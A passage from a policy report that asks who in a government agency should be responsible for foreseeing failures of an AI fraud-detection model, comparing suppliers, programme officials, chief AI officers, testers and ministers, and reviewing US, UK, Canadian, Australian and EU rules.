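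The duty to anticipate thus requires an owner to search for possible failures, but not to guarantee results. An owner who never tests the model on old claims has failed in this duty, even if by luck nobody gets hurt. If the owner tested properly and monitoring caught the problem with the delivery riders within weeks, the duty has been met, although some riders were paid late.

The agency has to judge whether the owner's search for possible failures suited the stakes, because an owner could otherwise make a cursory search, find nothing and claim to have done enough. The agency should also compensate the people its system harms, whether or not the owner was at fault. Otherwise the riders would bear the loss from a failure that nobody could have foreseen.

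### The supplier or the agency

There is a good case for giving the duty to the supplier. It built the model, knows the training data, and can retrain the model if something is wrong. It also seems sensible to give the task to whoever can do it most cheaply. If 40 agencies buy the same product, one thorough search for failures by the supplier could replace 40 searches by people who understand the product less.

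That last premise has a long history in the economics of law. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) start from the idea that society should weigh an activity's benefits against its costs, and the costs of accidents against the costs of avoiding them. When it is unclear whether a benefit is worth its cost, they would put the cost on whoever is best placed to judge. For accidents, this suggests putting it on the party who can avoid them most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, they would put it on the party who can most easily bargain with the others to get whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply to do so. Because bargaining always has costs, society must also decide when to rely on it and when to have the state impose an answer.

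Their advice for uncertain cases favours making the benefits agency responsible. The agency could protect the seasonal workers by paying them until a caseworker has read their claims, or the supplier could retrain the model to flag fewer of them. It is hard to know beforehand which would be cheaper, but the agency can pay the supplier to retrain the model, whereas the supplier has no practical way to get a government payment rule changed. The claimants can't bargain with either, so they are the worst people to leave with the cost. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, complains that Calabresi condemned existing accident law without studying how it worked in practice. This argument needs a similar check, because some suppliers will be much better placed than others to prevent failures.

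*Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (Sill, 2026) also puts the responsibility on agencies. Sill, a policy analyst at the libertarian American think tank Reason Foundation, thinks AI can help government speed up well-defined routine work and free staff for complex cases. But he worries about its use to influence decisions about people's rights, benefits or safety without adequate testing and oversight. He wants clear rules, human oversight and enforceable accountability for both vendors' systems and those agencies run themselves.

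In one of his two examples, which is almost the same as the invented agency's problem, a system wrongly marks a benefit application as suspicious, and the applicant has to wait for help while staff review it. In the other, a police system wrongly connects a person or vehicle to an investigation, and officers go and question someone. A vendor's software may make the mistake in each case, but only the agency can withhold the money or send the officers. This is a good reason for the agency to answer for the outcome, although it doesn't settle who inside the agency should look for possible failures. Thompson warns that if we hold only organisations responsible, their members are either all equally to blame or all excused.

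The agency could still pay the supplier to study how claims move through the office, which would give the supplier the knowledge it lacks. But the supplier would still want the sale and couldn't stop the agency from using the model. EPIC, an American privacy group that drew on 621 state contracts, lists weaker government accountability among the risks of relying on private systems. Agencies also may not ask vendors about bias testing, access to training data or how a model makes its decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* (2026) points out that an agency's access to logs, test information and notices of changes depends on its contract. The contract should therefore require the supplier to test its model and disclose what it finds, and someone at the agency has to insist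 on those terms.

### The programme official and the chief AI officer

The case for giving the duty to the programme official is that they run the agency's procedures, and a wrong flag leads to late rent only because of those procedures. The official can therefore easily find the failure and fix it by changing what happens to a flagged claim. They also already answer for the programme's results, so complaints will reach them whoever owns the system.

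The official usually wants to launch the model. Suppose a wrong claim costs the agency $1,000 on average and the model would catch 16,000 of them a year. That would save $16 million a year, so each month of delay costs about $1.3 million in savings that the official has probably promised to somebody. The seasonal workers' late rent doesn't appear in the agency's budget. Officials can face this pressure without being corrupt. Thompson gives the example of officials whose legitimate goal of increasing energy supplies conflicts with their responsibility for safe drilling.

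Giving the duty to someone else wouldn't remove the pressure. The official would still run the programme and control most of the information about it, and would have a good excuse for not looking for failures. It seems better to leave the duty with the official and have someone with nothing to gain from the launch check the work. Even this can fail if officials hide things from the checker, as they did with Robodebt.

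Most programme officials also know little about machine learning. They can get that knowledge from the data team, and they mainly need to understand the results. Suppose the model flags 12% of seasonal workers' correct claims and 2.5% of everyone else's. An official can see that something is wrong without knowing how the model treats irregular earnings.

The chief AI officer would understand the model better, and could use a failure in one system as a reason to examine the others. The officer also has less to gain from any one programme's savings, unless the agency has told the officer to get as many AI systems into use as possible. But if the agency has 200 AI systems and the officer has six staff who each work 220 days a year, they have less than seven days a year for each system, which is too little time to discover an obscure payment rule.

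If the officer instead spent 66 days on each of the 20 riskiest systems, somebody would first have to identify those 20, and the fraud model may look harmless to anyone who hasn't heard of the payment rule. The officer would do more good by setting the method for searches, lending specialists to owners, and holding back a launch when an owner hasn't searched properly.

### Testers and regulators

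An independent test office would probably look harder for problems than anyone in the programme would. Its staff would have no other job, and neither they nor their managers would gain from a launch.

Independent testers are not always independent in practice. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, reports that cloud companies pay the independent assessors who check their security claims for the US government. An agency can avoid this by paying the testers itself, but independence can also go too far. If everyone blames testers for the failures they miss and nobody blames them for delaying a useful system, they will always want another test. Testers also can't rewrite the payment rule, so they are more useful for criticizing the owner's work than for holding the duty themselves.

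Several agencies may use the same model, so a failure in one is a warning to the rest. It therefore makes sense for a central body or regulator to collect reports of failures and share them with all the agencies. But the central body knows only what it can get agencies to tell it. *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (Copeland and Glaberson, 2026) reports that California announced under a new law that its state government used no high-risk AI systems, and later discovered that its agencies had been using at least six.

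Powers to inspect agencies would help, but many countries have no suitable body to hold them. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found independent oversight bodies in only 28 of 135 countries, and fewer than one in five countries required disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems. Existing bodies can also be vulnerable to cuts. Dudley describes how a tiny federal office meant to ensure the security of cloud services became an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. Even a well-funded regulator is unlikely to learn about one agency's payment rule before the claimants do.

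### The minister and the caseworker

Ministers and agency heads have the most authority. They can stop any system, settle disputes between departments and change rules that programme officials cannot. They will also have to explain a disaster in public, which gives them a reason to prevent it.

Political leaders know little about any one AI system, and may already have promised it to voters. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) says that too many leaders accept claims about AI's public benefit at face value and plan how to implement a system before vetting it. A minister could rely on briefings, but then the job of foreseeing failures would fall to whoever prepares them. Thompson observes that leaders who "take responsibility" after a failure typically suffer few consequences, and that the search for other responsible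 people often stops there.

Leaders are better at acting on evidence once they have it, as Moffet-Massey did in Michigan and Groot Wassink did in Amsterdam. If an agency wants to use a system despite knowing of a serious risk, a leader should sign the decision.

The caseworker deals with the flagged claims every day and may be the first to notice that many of them come from fruit pickers. An agency may also say that the caseworker makes the final decision, which seems to make the caseworker responsible for it.

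Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gives a good reason to resist this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the people who operate a complex system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology's reputation. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. They could not read the reactor's water level directly and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. News coverage blamed human error, although managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

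In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who were used to monitoring the autopilot, had to take control, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on that plane.

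Elish picked these cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't tell us how common the pattern is. She also describes an exception, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The accidents became public only about two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish thinks operators are most at risk of blame just after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

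Caseworkers, like the operators at Three Mile Island, lack important information that exists elsewhere. The model flags 45,400 claims a year, 29,400 of them correctly. If 100 caseworkers share them equally, each reads 454 claims, of which 294 are correctly flagged, and about 59 of those come from seasonal workers. The caseworker can't tell whether 59 is a lot, because they never see the claims the model didn't flag. Caseworkers should be able to report a suspicion and get an answer, but it would be unfair to make them responsible for foreseeing failures.

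### The candidates compared

For the benefits agency, the comparison comes out as follows.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Control | Reason to look hard | Authority to stop | Distance from launch | Best role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Knows the model, not its use | Model only | Some, if the contract demands it | None | Poor | Test the model and disclose faults |
| Programme official | Knows the use, not the model | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Owner |
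| Chief AI officer | Fair on both | Limited | Fair | If the agency grants it | Fair | Set methods, lend experts |
| Test office | Good on the model, fair on its use | None | Good | If the agency grants it | Good | Test and criticise |
| Central body or regulator | Poor | Limited | Fair | If the law grants it | Good | Collect and share failures |
| Agency head or minister | Poor | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Decide on serious known risks |
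| Caseworker | Knows flagged claims only | None | Fair | None | Good | Report suspicions |

Adding up the good marks would be misleading, because some weaknesses are easier to fix than others. The programme official can get technical knowledge from the data team and the supplier, and an outside reviewer can provide the distance. Authority is harder to give to someone who lacks it. An agency could give the test office a veto, but that would only stop the model. Someone would still have to change the payment rule, and care enough about the seasonal workers to do it.

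This answer depends on the agency. If the payment rule belonged to another department, the programme official would have much less control, so the case for a more senior owner would be stronger.

### One owner or several

Relying on one person to foresee failures is risky. The programme official might fall ill or miss something, and colleagues might stop looking because they know somebody else is doing it. Sharing the work should help, but only if everyone keeps looking.

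Suppose the late payments would cost seasonal workers $1 million a year. A search by the official costs $20,000 and has a 70% chance of finding the problem, while a search by the supplier costs $60,000 and has a 30% chance. In the last row, both search, but each is less careful because the other is searching too, so the official's chance falls to 50% and the supplier's to 10%.

| Who searches | Cost of searching | Chance that the problem is missed | Expected harm | Total |
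|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier alone | $60,000 | 70% | $700,000 | $760,000 |
| Official alone | $20,000 | 30% | $300,000 | $320,000 |
| Both, independently | $80,000 | 21% | $210,000 | $290,000 |
| Both, each relying on the other | $80,000 | 45% | $450,000 | $530,000 |

The official is clearly the cheapest avoider here, but having the supplier search as well is still worthwhile. If the two rely on each other, however, the result is much worse than if the official had worked alone. The numbers are invented, and nobody in a real agency would know the chances so exactly. Still, based on this example, it seems reasonable to have several people search and to require one owner to make sure that each of them did.

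### How senior the owner should be

Senior officials have more authority, but junior ones usually know more about the system. A good compromise is to choose the most junior official who can stop the system and change the procedures around it without asking permission. In the benefits agency, this is the programme official. In Michigan, it may have been the director, since she approved the changes to MiDAS. In Amsterdam, de Koning could have been a proper owner only if he had Groot Wassink's power to stop the pilot.

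The duty should not go to a data analyst who can't stop the launch, even though analysts know the model well and cost less. An analyst in that position can do little except take the blame afterwards, as in Elish's crumple zone.

Programme officials can end up in the same position if their superiors overrule them. To prevent this, superiors should answer an owner's request for a delay in writing and sign any refusal. Some decisions should rest with senior officials anyway. Xavier wants them to define how much risk is acceptable, approve the thresholds for escalating a problem and provide the resources for monitoring. He argues that when nobody clearly has these tasks, agencies tend to swing between using AI too little and experimenting with it without control.

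### Searching beforehand or paying afterwards

An economist might think lawmakers don't need to assign this duty. If agencies had to pay for the harm their systems cause, they would look for failures without being told to. They could also choose who should be responsible for doing so, since they know their own offices better than any lawmaker does.

There is also an argument for making agencies pay for harm even when they have been careful. According to *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, people who must pay for every accident they cause will consider how much of a risky activity to do, as well as how carefully to do it. If they pay only when they are careless, they can do as much of it as they like with due care. An agency that had to pay for all the harm would therefore have a reason to ask whether it should be scoring a million claims at all.

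Liability seems to make people more careful. Posner cites research showing that liability for negligence reduces accidents, including car accidents, partly through its effect on insurance premiums. But a driver who causes an accident pays the higher premiums personally, while an agency pays with public money, perhaps years later, when the officials who launched the system have moved on.

Many harms of this kind also never reach a court. If the model flags 5,880 correct claims from seasonal workers and the delays cost them $1 million, the average loss is about $170 per claim, and few people would sue over that. Those who do may struggle to win. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) explains that American judges must set aside arbitrary decisions by agencies, but may be unable to tell whether a decision made with AI was reasonable. The reason a model gives for its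 output may not be the real one.

Liability can discourage owners from looking for failures. An owner who records that the model flags too many seasonal workers creates evidence for a lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody look. This is a serious problem if the agency pays only when it has been negligent. If the agency compensates everyone its system harms, the written finding adds little to what it owes, and a thorough record protects an owner who did the job well.

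A court or an auditor needs that record too. Nextgov argues that accountability becomes "largely performative" if the government can't reconstruct who approved a system and with what limits, what changed later, and who chose to keep relying on the system. These things are easiest to record when they happen, and the owner is the obvious person to do it.

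## How governments assign the duty today

At the benefits agency, the duty is best given to the programme official, with the work checked by someone who gains nothing from the launch. Some governments' rules come close to this. Canada gives the duty to the senior official in charge of the programme, and Australia now wants a named owner for each important use of AI. The United States recommends the programme official but doesn't require this, and the European Union gives duties to organisations, which then choose a person. Most of these rules define who oversees AI in general more clearly than who must look for failures in a particular system. They are weakest on old procedures like the payment rule, which aren't AI but can cause harm when they act on its output.

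### The American memorandum

The main rule for US federal agencies is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum usually called M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued it in April 2025 to replace a memorandum from the Biden administration.

Each agency must have a chief AI officer. At least 57 agencies had already filled the post by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). The officer keeps an inventory of the agency's *use cases*, or particular uses of AI, and sets up the processes by which the agency decides which use cases are risky, reviews them and monitors them. OMB doesn't ask the officer to search individual systems for failures, which is sensible because an officer with 200 systems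 couldn't do it properly.

But OMB also wants the officer to promote AI. It tells agencies to choose someone to "champion their agency's AI goals", and puts innovation and adoption first among the officer's tasks. This gives the officer some stake in each launch and makes them a weaker check on programme officials.

The officers also vary widely in what they can do. Langevin reports in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) that some are career officials with technical expertise and their own staff, while others hold the post temporarily or alongside unrelated work.

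The largest agencies must also have an AI governance board. The agency's second-in-command chairs it, the chief AI officer is vice-chair, and its members must include people who deal with law, privacy, civil rights, budgets, statistics and computer security. Officials from the programmes that use AI need to be on the board only "when relevant". In the benefits agency, leaving them out would be a mistake because they are the most likely to remember the payment rule.

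Agency heads must enable "trained and accountable agency officials at the lowest appropriate level" to identify, assess, mitigate and accept the risks of each use case. OMB doesn't explain what makes a level appropriate, but in a footnote it encourages agencies to choose officials who are "accountable for the mission outcome of the AI use case", which for the fraud model means the programme official.

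This is good advice, but agencies don't have to follow it. An agency could give the job to a manager in the data team and argue that this level was appropriate. The manager would know the model well but couldn't change the payment rule, and might not know about it. OMB could prevent this by requiring the official to have the power to stop the system and change the procedures around it.

OMB's wording also allows one official to look for the risks, judge how serious they are and accept them on the agency's behalf. If the programme official finds that the model flags too many seasonal workers, the same official can decide this is tolerable. OMB partly addresses this by requiring an independent review of the riskiest systems before anyone accepts the risk.

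Agencies have used their discretion in different ways. Langevin compared four agencies' published plans for complying with the memorandum. The Department of Homeland Security has its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, and the Department of Labor has a form that gives each use case a risk category. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, has a safety team that looks at potentially high-impact uses. At the much smaller Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, the group in charge of AI was still working out its procedures.

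Langevin worries that small agencies will end up with weaker safeguards even when their systems affect poor or marginalised people most. That seems likely, since a small agency has to write much the same procedures as a large one but has far fewer staff. Four plans are too few to measure the problem, though, and a good plan doesn't guarantee that anyone is looking for unintended failures.

### Has anything changed since 2025?

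OMB doesn't appear to have amended M-25-21. In December 2025 it issued a separate memorandum on contracts for large language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and they must give staff a way to report outputs that break the new principles. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It adds to what agencies put in contracts, but doesn't specify who should look for failures.

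The most visible change is in vocabulary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" (White House, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents, and the legal definition of AI stays the same for now. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term.

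The change could still confuse someone trying to work out who is responsible for a system. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that the department has extended the new wording to official titles. Its chief AI officer may therefore now have a different title. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that other agencies use both terms, sometimes on the same web page.

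The two terms also differ slightly in what they cover. Giella quotes the order's definition, which comes from one federal statute and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. M-25-21 takes its definition from a different statute and leaves out systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Read literally, a fraud system built entirely on fixed rules might count as Super Intelligence but not as AI under the memorandum. An agency should therefore use the memorandum's definition to determine whether the safeguards apply.

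That exclusion matters more than the name because MiDAS and Robodebt both followed rules that people had written. MiDAS belonged to a state, and M-25-21 covers only federal agencies, but even if a US federal agency had run both systems, the memorandum would probably not have required anyone to look for failures in them. People harmed by a bad rule lose just as much money as people harmed by a learning system, although learning systems fail in ways that are harder to predict.

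### Which systems count as high-impact

M-25-21 reserves its strictest requirements, including testing before launch, for *high-impact AI*. This is AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, jobs, credit or government services.

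An official therefore has to judge whether the decision seriously affects one of these interests and whether the AI's output is a principal basis for it. The second question is usually harder, because most government decisions rest on several factors and OMB doesn't say how much weight makes a basis a principal one. OMB does say that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

To make this easier, OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, ranging from medical diagnosis and traffic control to predicting crime. One category covers public benefits and includes the "detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services", which describes the fraud model almost exactly. The list isn't exhaustive, and it is shorter than the Biden administration's. Brookings notes that it omits some uses from the earlier list, such as those involving election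 infrastructure.

An official can overcome the presumption by writing down why a use doesn't meet the definition and notifying the chief AI officer, who doesn't have to approve the decision but can revisit it at any time. The agency must publish a summary of the reasons where the law allows. In practice, the official's view stands unless somebody objects, and the official may well be the person who wants to launch the system.

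OMB presumes that a use on its list is high-impact if the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action, but whether it does is usually what is in dispute. An official who believes that the AI merely assists staff could argue that the presumption never applied. The sensible reading is that every listed use needs a written explanation, because otherwise the list would have little effect.

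Whether a model's output is a principal basis for an important decision depends largely on which decision the official has in mind. For the fraud model, the programme official might write that a caseworker reads every flagged claim and decides whether it is wrong. On that description, the model only selects which claims the caseworker reads, so its output might not qualify.

But the agency stops payment on all 45,400 flagged claims before any caseworker has looked at them, solely because they were flagged. If the official writes down this decision to withhold money, the model is clearly high-impact. Both descriptions are accurate, so an official who has forgotten the payment rule could honestly choose the first. The agency would then skip the safeguards that might have reminded somebody of the rule.

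The memorandum also applies only to the functions of a system that use AI. The payment software uses no AI, so an official could reasonably think it falls outside the rules. But the assessment that OMB requires for high-impact systems must cover the potential impacts of using the AI, and late rent is surely one of them. A careful official would include the payment rule, though the memorandum doesn't explicitly require it.

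The classification also affects what outsiders learn about an agency's AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allowed agencies to report some uses on a single form but required them to report every high-impact use individually.

### The argument over AI in federal hiring

Hiring shows how widely views can differ on what counts as a principal basis. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes "pre-employment screening" and hiring. But in August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact.

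OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) covers four kinds of use:

- drafting job descriptions, announcements and interview questions
- helping officials evaluate applicants, for example by screening and summarising applications
- checking that a candidate's file is complete before the final offer
- analysing past hiring as a whole, without affecting any individual

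The second is the most controversial. OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the evidence, examines the logic and adopts the result, the official's review justifies the decision rather than the AI's output. OPM says this is different from claiming that having a human in the process is enough. It calls its test "functional, not formal", and tells officials to identify what actually justified a decision.

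OPM applies the same test to systems that score and rank candidates. These can also fall outside the high-impact category if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the candidate's own answers, review how the system arrived at it, and certify the result. If the AI alone produces the score and nobody can check how, OPM thinks the use is probably high-impact, even if a human signs it. OPM also says the agency must treat the use as high-impact if officials merely ratify the AI's recommendations.

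OPM had a practical reason to write this guidance. Its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* says that hiring takes an average of 87 days (the government's target is 80) and that agencies were being "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. Caution does harm if good applicants take other jobs while they wait, and it would be silly to require a full impact assessment for software that drafts job advertisements for a specialist to rewrite.

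Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected to the treatment of applicant evaluations. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), he argued that summaries and recommendations of candidates will strongly influence who gets the job, even when a person makes the final choice. He added that agencies have often concluded in their inventories that AI isn't high-impact if it doesn't make the decision directly.

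OPM's test is stricter than the one Anex-Ries attributes to those agencies, but an agency would find it hard to meet the test and still save much time. Suppose 500 people apply for a job, and a specialist needs 20 minutes to read an application but two minutes to read a summary of it. Reading all the applications takes about 167 hours, and reading only the summaries takes about 17. The agency saves those 150 hours by not reading the applications, which would make the AI a principal basis for the decision. A reviewer who still checks each application could save some time, since a summary with page references makes checking quicker.

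Officials also have to classify the system before they use it, when they can't yet know whether they will review each case independently once they are busy and the AI is usually right. OPM wants an official to be able to reach the same result from the original documents. An agency could test this by having some officials decide cases without the AI and comparing the results, but it would then be doing much of the testing that the classification was supposed to excuse it from.

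To try to prevent abuse, OPM still requires officials to document their reasoning. Their agency must also check periodically that the AI applies veterans' preference correctly, that disabled applicants can use the process and that people can ask for a decision to be reconsidered. The guidance provides model wording for the written determination, including a promise to revisit the determination if audits show that the human review isn't working. This wording helps conscientious officials cover everything, but it also makes it easier to fill in the blanks in a hurry.

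OPM's guidance is not binding in the way that M-25-21 is. OPM says that its views are not official OMB determinations, that agencies remain responsible for their own determinations, and that M-25-21 prevails if the two documents conflict.

The guidance doesn't cover benefits, but its reasoning would count against the benefits agency. OPM accepts that delaying a job offer affects a person's access to employment, so it wants officials to verify a flag before they remove a candidate over it. The benefits agency instead withholds the money first and checks the flag later. If it paid people until a caseworker had read their claims, it would have a better argument that the model was not high-impact, and the seasonal workers would get their money on time.

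### Senior officers in British defence

The UK's Ministry of Defence similarly separates overseeing AI from searching a particular system for failures, and states the division more openly. After the ministry published detailed rules on AI in 2024, each of its 17 component organisations nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These organisations include the Army, the Royal Navy, the defence science laboratory and the body that charts the seas.

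The senior officers must make sure their organisation has suitable policies and processes, trains its staff, and has a way to pass serious problems upwards. Each year they submit a statement on whether the organisation follows the ministry's AI principles, backed by auditable evidence. They usually delegate the detailed work to specialists.

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report based on these statements, also says that the officers don't develop, test or certify AI systems, and aren't responsible for assurance of individual systems or for using them in operations. The ministry calls the role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical".

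The ministry's written list is useful because a title like Responsible AI Senior Officer could easily lead a project team to think that the officer was looking for failures, just as the chief AI officer's title might in the benefits agency. The list makes clear that the officer isn't, but it doesn't specify who is, except that most risks are managed locally and more significant ones are escalated to more senior staff.

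Like OMB, the ministry wants risks handled at "the lowest appropriate level", but it also says, as OMB does not, that novel, contentious or higher-risk uses may need approval from very senior people, including ministers. Somebody junior must first recognise the system as risky, though, and the fraud model would look routine to anyone who didn't know what happened to a flagged claim.

The ministry says its implementation of responsible AI is at a "formative stage". The greatest challenge across all the statements was a shortage of qualified and experienced people. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority said they weren't yet using AI. Some senior officers relied on technical experts who helped them alongside their main jobs. The ministry thinks larger organisations will need dedicated teams, and that working-level officers who can report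 to the senior officer have worked well where organisations have tried them.

Buying AI is another weak point. Organisations wanted more consistent contract terms, and the ministry admits that some lack the experience to be "intelligent customers". An organisation that can't tell a good AI product from a bad one is unlikely to ask the supplier the right questions about failures.

The report discusses skills openly but gives outsiders little to check. It names no delayed or cancelled AI systems, gives no count of incidents, and relies on senior officers' accounts of their own organisations. It concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity but publishes no figures for either. The conclusion may still be right, and defence has good reasons to keep some details secret. But the report is stronger evidence that the ministry has appointed people than that they have found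 any problems.

Suppose the ministry used the fraud model on claims from injured veterans. The senior officer would ensure the organisation had a process for examining AI systems and a way to raise concerns. The project team would examine the model, and the payments staff would deal with claimants. Whether anyone connected the examination with the payments staff's work would depend on the project team.

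### Britain's civil departments

UK civil departments work mostly from guidance. The AI Playbook for the UK Government, published in 2025, gives civil servants ten principles, including understanding AI's limits and keeping meaningful human control at the right stages. The newer risk management toolkit describes how teams should look for failures, including unlikely ones. Both address teams and departments in general, so each department still has to decide which person must do each task.

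The UK government can draw on older arrangements to assign this duty. The top civil servant in each department is normally its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends public money. A large project usually has a senior responsible owner, who is accountable for its success. For a fraud model, this person would probably also be a good choice as owner in the sense used here, but only if the job continued after the project ended and the model went into daily use. Many failures, like the one with the delivery riders, happen long after the project team has moved on.

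Central departments must also publish a record of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Under this Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the department describes the tool, its risks and how people use it, and identifies the senior responsible owner. The standard can cover simple tools as well as learning systems. This modest requirement links each system to a responsible role, which journalists and claimants can use to begin their inquiries, but it doesn't require the person in that role to have looked for possible failures.

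### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is more definite. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for how departments operate, introduced it in 2019 and last revised it substantially in 2025. The directive makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, responsible for most of its requirements unless the head of the department names somebody else. In this report's terms, the programme official is the owner by default.

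The directive covers systems that make decisions about people or help officials make them. This makes it harder than under M-25-21 to argue that a system is exempt because it only assists staff. The directive also covers systems that follow fixed rules, so it would apply to new systems like Robodebt and MiDAS.

Before launch, the responsible official must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, the decision, the data and the people affected. The answers produce an impact score, calculated as a percentage of the maximum, which determines which of four levels the system falls into.

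| Level | Score | Expected impact | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, easily reversed and brief | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and lasting | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and permanent | Treasury Board |

The requirements become stricter with each level. From Level II, at least one outside expert must review the system. At Levels III and IV, a person must also make the final decision. At every level, the department must test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch.

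The fraud model could belong at Level II, because a late payment is reversible, or at Level III, because an eviction caused by a late payment is much harder to reverse. An official who doesn't know about the payment rule will think only about the delay in reviewing a claim, and will probably choose Level II.

If a department scores at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, for example by consulting people or planning bias tests, the tool takes 15% off the impact score. A fraud model that scored 58% would then drop below 50%, from Level III to Level II, and would no longer need approval from the head of the department. Encouraging safeguards makes sense, but the answers come from the programme that wants to use the system, and a department can promise more than it later does. Even a good plan to look for failures is a poor reason to remove the head's approval, because the head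 might ask what failures were found.

The older payment system might also fall outside the directive, which originally applied to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. The benefits agency wrote its payment rule long before it bought the model. If the directive doesn't cover the payment software, the assessment would include it only if the official knew to consider it. Canada does at least give the task to someone who is likely to know.

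### Australia after Robodebt

In Australia, the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government applies to most federal agencies, but not to defence or the intelligence services. Its first version, from 2024, required each agency to name accountable officials for implementing the policy. Like chief AI officers, these officials oversaw the agency's use of AI as a whole.

A second version took effect on December 15, 2025. It also requires an *accountable use case owner* for each AI use that meets the policy's threshold. The threshold depends on factors such as whether the AI could materially influence a decision about somebody. Agencies must keep an internal register of these uses and assess their impact, and a board or senior executive must govern the high-risk ones. Agencies had time to phase in these requirements, so many of the owners are new to the role.

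This is close to the arrangement recommended here. An agency must now be able to say who is in charge of the fraud model, not just that someone is in charge of AI. The policy still lets the agency choose the owner, though. The choice matters because a programme official could change what happens to a flagged claim, whereas a technology manager might own the use case on paper but have no say over payments.

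The policy probably would not have applied to Robodebt, because it covers AI and averaging income is ordinary arithmetic. The Royal Commission's recommendations on legal advice and tribunal decisions would have been more useful there. For a scheme like Robodebt, Australia relies on departments' usual duties and on officials' willingness to pass on bad news, which failed before.

### Providers and deployers in the European Union

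The EU's AI Act, which is a law rather than an instruction to officials, divides the work between two kinds of organisation. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. In the invented example, the supplier is the provider and the benefits agency is the deployer.

For a high-risk system, the provider must identify the known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended, and must consider foreseeable misuse. It must also reduce those risks, test the system and keep collecting information after the sale. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

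Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The assessment must describe the process in which the body will use the system, the groups of people it is likely to affect, the specific harms those groups might suffer, and what the body will do if those harms occur.

This requirement suits the seasonal workers' problem unusually well. The supplier could search diligently and still miss the agency's rule of stopping payment when the model flags a claim. An agency that described its own process honestly would have to write that rule down and then consider which groups it might hurt. Of the rules compared here, the EU's come closest to requiring someone to examine the model together with the office that uses it.

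The Act assigns the assessment to the deployer as an organisation. It doesn't require the programme official to do it, so an agency might ask its lawyers or its data protection officer, who could explain the law well but describe the payments only vaguely. The Act is more specific about who oversees the system in use, but these overseers may be caseworkers, who see only the flagged claims.

The Act's scope is also disputed, much as in the American case. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them. A model that picks claims for review doesn't clearly do any of these, although the agency stops payment as a result. A listed system is also exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. A model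 that scores claimants for possible fraud probably does profile them. The provider makes this judgement first, so the supplier would decide whether its model was high-risk without having heard of the payment rule.

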